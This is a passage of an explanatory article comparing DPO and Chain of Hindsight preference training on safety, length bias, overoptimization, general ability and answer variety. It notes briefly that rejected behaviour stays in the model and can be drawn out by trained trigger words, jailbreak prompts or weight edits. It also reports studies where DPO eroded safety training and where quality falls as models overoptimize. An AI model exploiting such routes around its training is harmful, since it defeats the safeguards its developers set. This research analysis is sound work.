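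Both methods leave the rejected behaviour in the model. With CoH, a user may be able to bring it out by typing a few words that the model was trained to follow. With DPO, someone has to find a prompt that gets around the training, or change the model's weights or activations. This extra difficulty protects a model much more when users can reach it only through a company's interface than when anybody can download it and make those changes.

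DPO can also weaken a model's earlier safety training. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on a larger model's answers to prompts about violence. An automatic filter then rated 95.6% of its answers to such prompts safe. This fell to 63.1% after they trained it further with DPO, using the larger model's answers as the chosen ones and the dataset's original answers as the rejected ones. Two other methods, KTO and ORPO, kept the rate above 95%, and Llama 3.1 showed no such drop after DPO. The result resembles the refusal experiment, where likelihood displacement made models less safe, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't test whether it was the cause here.

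### Revising an answer on request

When Liu and colleagues asked the models to improve their summaries, only the CoH model produced better ones, although the RLHF model's first summary had scored well.

Liu and colleagues infer that the RLHF model can't understand what people intend. A simpler explanation is that only the CoH model was trained on the task. Its training texts had the same form as the test, with a weaker summary followed by a better one, whereas PPO rewards single summaries. The RLHF model's good first summary may also have left less room for improvement.

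The test didn't include a DPO model. DPO preference pairs contain no earlier draft in the prompt unless someone adds one, so DPO alone doesn't train a model to revise. The model would have to learn this during SFT, from conversations in which a user asks for changes. Assistants trained on such conversations might revise as well as a CoH model or better, but Liu and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, since its models started from pretrained ones.

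### General abilities after CoH

Fine-tuning on preferences can make a model worse at other tasks, which researchers call the "alignment tax". Liu and colleagues checked for it on 22 standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension, science questions and common sense. The table shows the average scores with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one, and with several.

| | GPT-J before training | SFT | CoH |
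|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.60 | 40.54 | 40.95 |
| One-shot | 42.53 | 42.53 | 43.14 |
| Few-shot | 39.38 | 39.59 | 39.98 |

SFT showed hardly any alignment tax, losing only 0.06 points in the zero-shot test and gaining 0.21 in the few-shot test. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present this comparison as a sign that CoH has a smaller alignment tax than SFT.

CoH's gain is also uneven across benchmarks. In the zero-shot test, it scored higher than the original GPT-J on 10 benchmarks, lower on 11 and the same on one. Most of the average gain comes from WSC, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. The WSC score rose from 36.5 to 42.8, and without it the average zero-shot gain shrinks from 0.35 points to 0.07. The scores for the original GPT-J come from its developers' report, so small differences may reflect the test set-up.

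CoH training did not noticeably damage general abilities. This may be because Liu and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the training, as they also did for SFT. They don't report general-ability scores for their RLHF model.

### Longer answers after DPO

DPO often makes answers much longer than the ones people preferred. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park et al. (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, where chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, the model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. GPT-4 rated the model highest at that point, and further training made its answers longer but not better.

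A preference for 4 extra tokens doesn't obviously explain a doubling in length. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but on answers the trained model wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward. The bias therefore showed up mainly on answers unlike those in the data, where the DPO loss has no direct control.

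The form of DPO's loss may also contribute, because it adds up the log ratios of all the tokens in an answer. The same change per token therefore counts for twice as much in an answer twice as long. If every token's log ratio is 0.05, the total is 10 for an answer of 200 tokens and 20 for one of 400 tokens.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the classic objective and repeat DPO's derivation. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer, Park and colleagues' loss for one pair is

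$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big] + \alpha\big[|y_w| - |y_l|\big]\Big)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5, because length already accounts for part of the preference. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73. Pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer therefore influence training the most.

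With this penalty, the model's answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's. Among models with the same average length, the penalty raised the win rate by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour long ones, so the penalty may have helped more than these figures indicate.

SimPO uses another remedy, length normalisation, which divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens so that length alone no longer adds to the total. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss counts an answer's probability, to separate the answer's content from its length. This made the output 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguish two meanings of "length" in such losses, the number of tokens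 and the number of pieces that the loss compares separately. DPO treats a whole answer as one piece, whereas their version can compare the two answers token by token, or in larger pieces, and add up the losses.

CoH should be less prone to this problem. After "Good:", an ideal CoH model writes answers with the same lengths as the chosen ones, which would average about 80 tokens for Anthropic's dialogues. Liu and colleagues don't report answer lengths, and the four pairs of summaries they print are too few to confirm or refute this prediction. The CoH model's summary is longer than the original GPT-J's in three pairs and about half as long in the fourth.

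### When more training makes DPO worse

Gao and colleagues found that a policy's quality declines when it trains too long against a reward model. The same decline occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

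As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates first rose and then fell. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with a weak KL constraint mostly peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models moved furthest and started to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues' formula for the decline also fitted these win rates well. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the good fit doesn't show that the two declines have the same cause. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to its weak control over answers missing from the data.

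As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the loss did not predict the win rate well, and neither did the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. A higher beta limits the decline but also reduces the improvement over the starting model.

It is less clear whether a length penalty prevents the decline. Park and colleagues found that a dialogue model trained with the penalty kept improving over two passes through the data, and they suggested that growing length explained why ordinary DPO peaks so early. The later study, with several of the same researchers, applied the penalty to summaries and still found a decline. Length is probably one of several features that DPO can exaggerate.

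CoH would presumably fail differently from DPO. It trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers, so too much training should make the model memorise them, as SFT does, rather than push it far beyond them. Liu and colleagues don't report how the quality of CoH's answers changes over a long training run.

### Variety and unfamiliar material

Karouzos and colleagues also measured how varied a model's summaries are. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Reddit posts, had it write 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and compared their meanings automatically. On a scale where 0 means all 16 have the same meaning, the SFT model scored 0.46 and the DPO model 0.24. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that a DPO model uses few distinct words and strongly favours some of them, and proposes choosing the training pairs for diversity as well as quality.

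*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion by counting variety only among outputs of acceptable quality. By that measure, training on preferences increased variety in meaning. The good outputs repeated each other more often, but there were so many more of them that total variety still rose. Wording and structure became less varied in programming tasks but more varied in creative writing. Someone who wants many usable answers may therefore benefit from DPO, even if a random sample of the trained model's answers looks more uniform.

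Karouzos and colleagues then had the models summarize news articles, which they hadn't been trained on. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

On news articles, DPO did about as well as GRPO and much better than SFT. DPO has been described as too specialised because its win rate fell by 31.8 points from Reddit posts to news articles, while GRPO's fell by only 3.8. But DPO's drop is large mainly because it did so well on Reddit posts.

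CoH uses the same next-token loss as SFT, so its answers should be about as varied as those of an SFT model. It might also share SFT's weakness on unfamiliar material, since it too learns by imitation. No published study has tested either prediction.

### Measured and inferred differences

In the table, "inferred" means the entry follows from the training method, not from an experiment. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is the only row for which the same researchers tested both methods. Those results come from Guo and colleagues' comparison on revised answers.

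| Behaviour | DPO | CoH |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rejected kind of answer | Measured: less often, but the ability remains | Inferred: on request, after a negative label |
| Improving a summary when asked | Not tested | Measured: yes, in one experiment |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Measured: no loss | Measured: no loss |
| Answer length | Measured: up to about double | Inferred: close to the chosen answers |
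| Effect of too much training | Measured: quality falls | Inferred: memorises the chosen answers |
| Variety of answers | Measured: lower or higher, depending on the measure | Inferred: similar to SFT |
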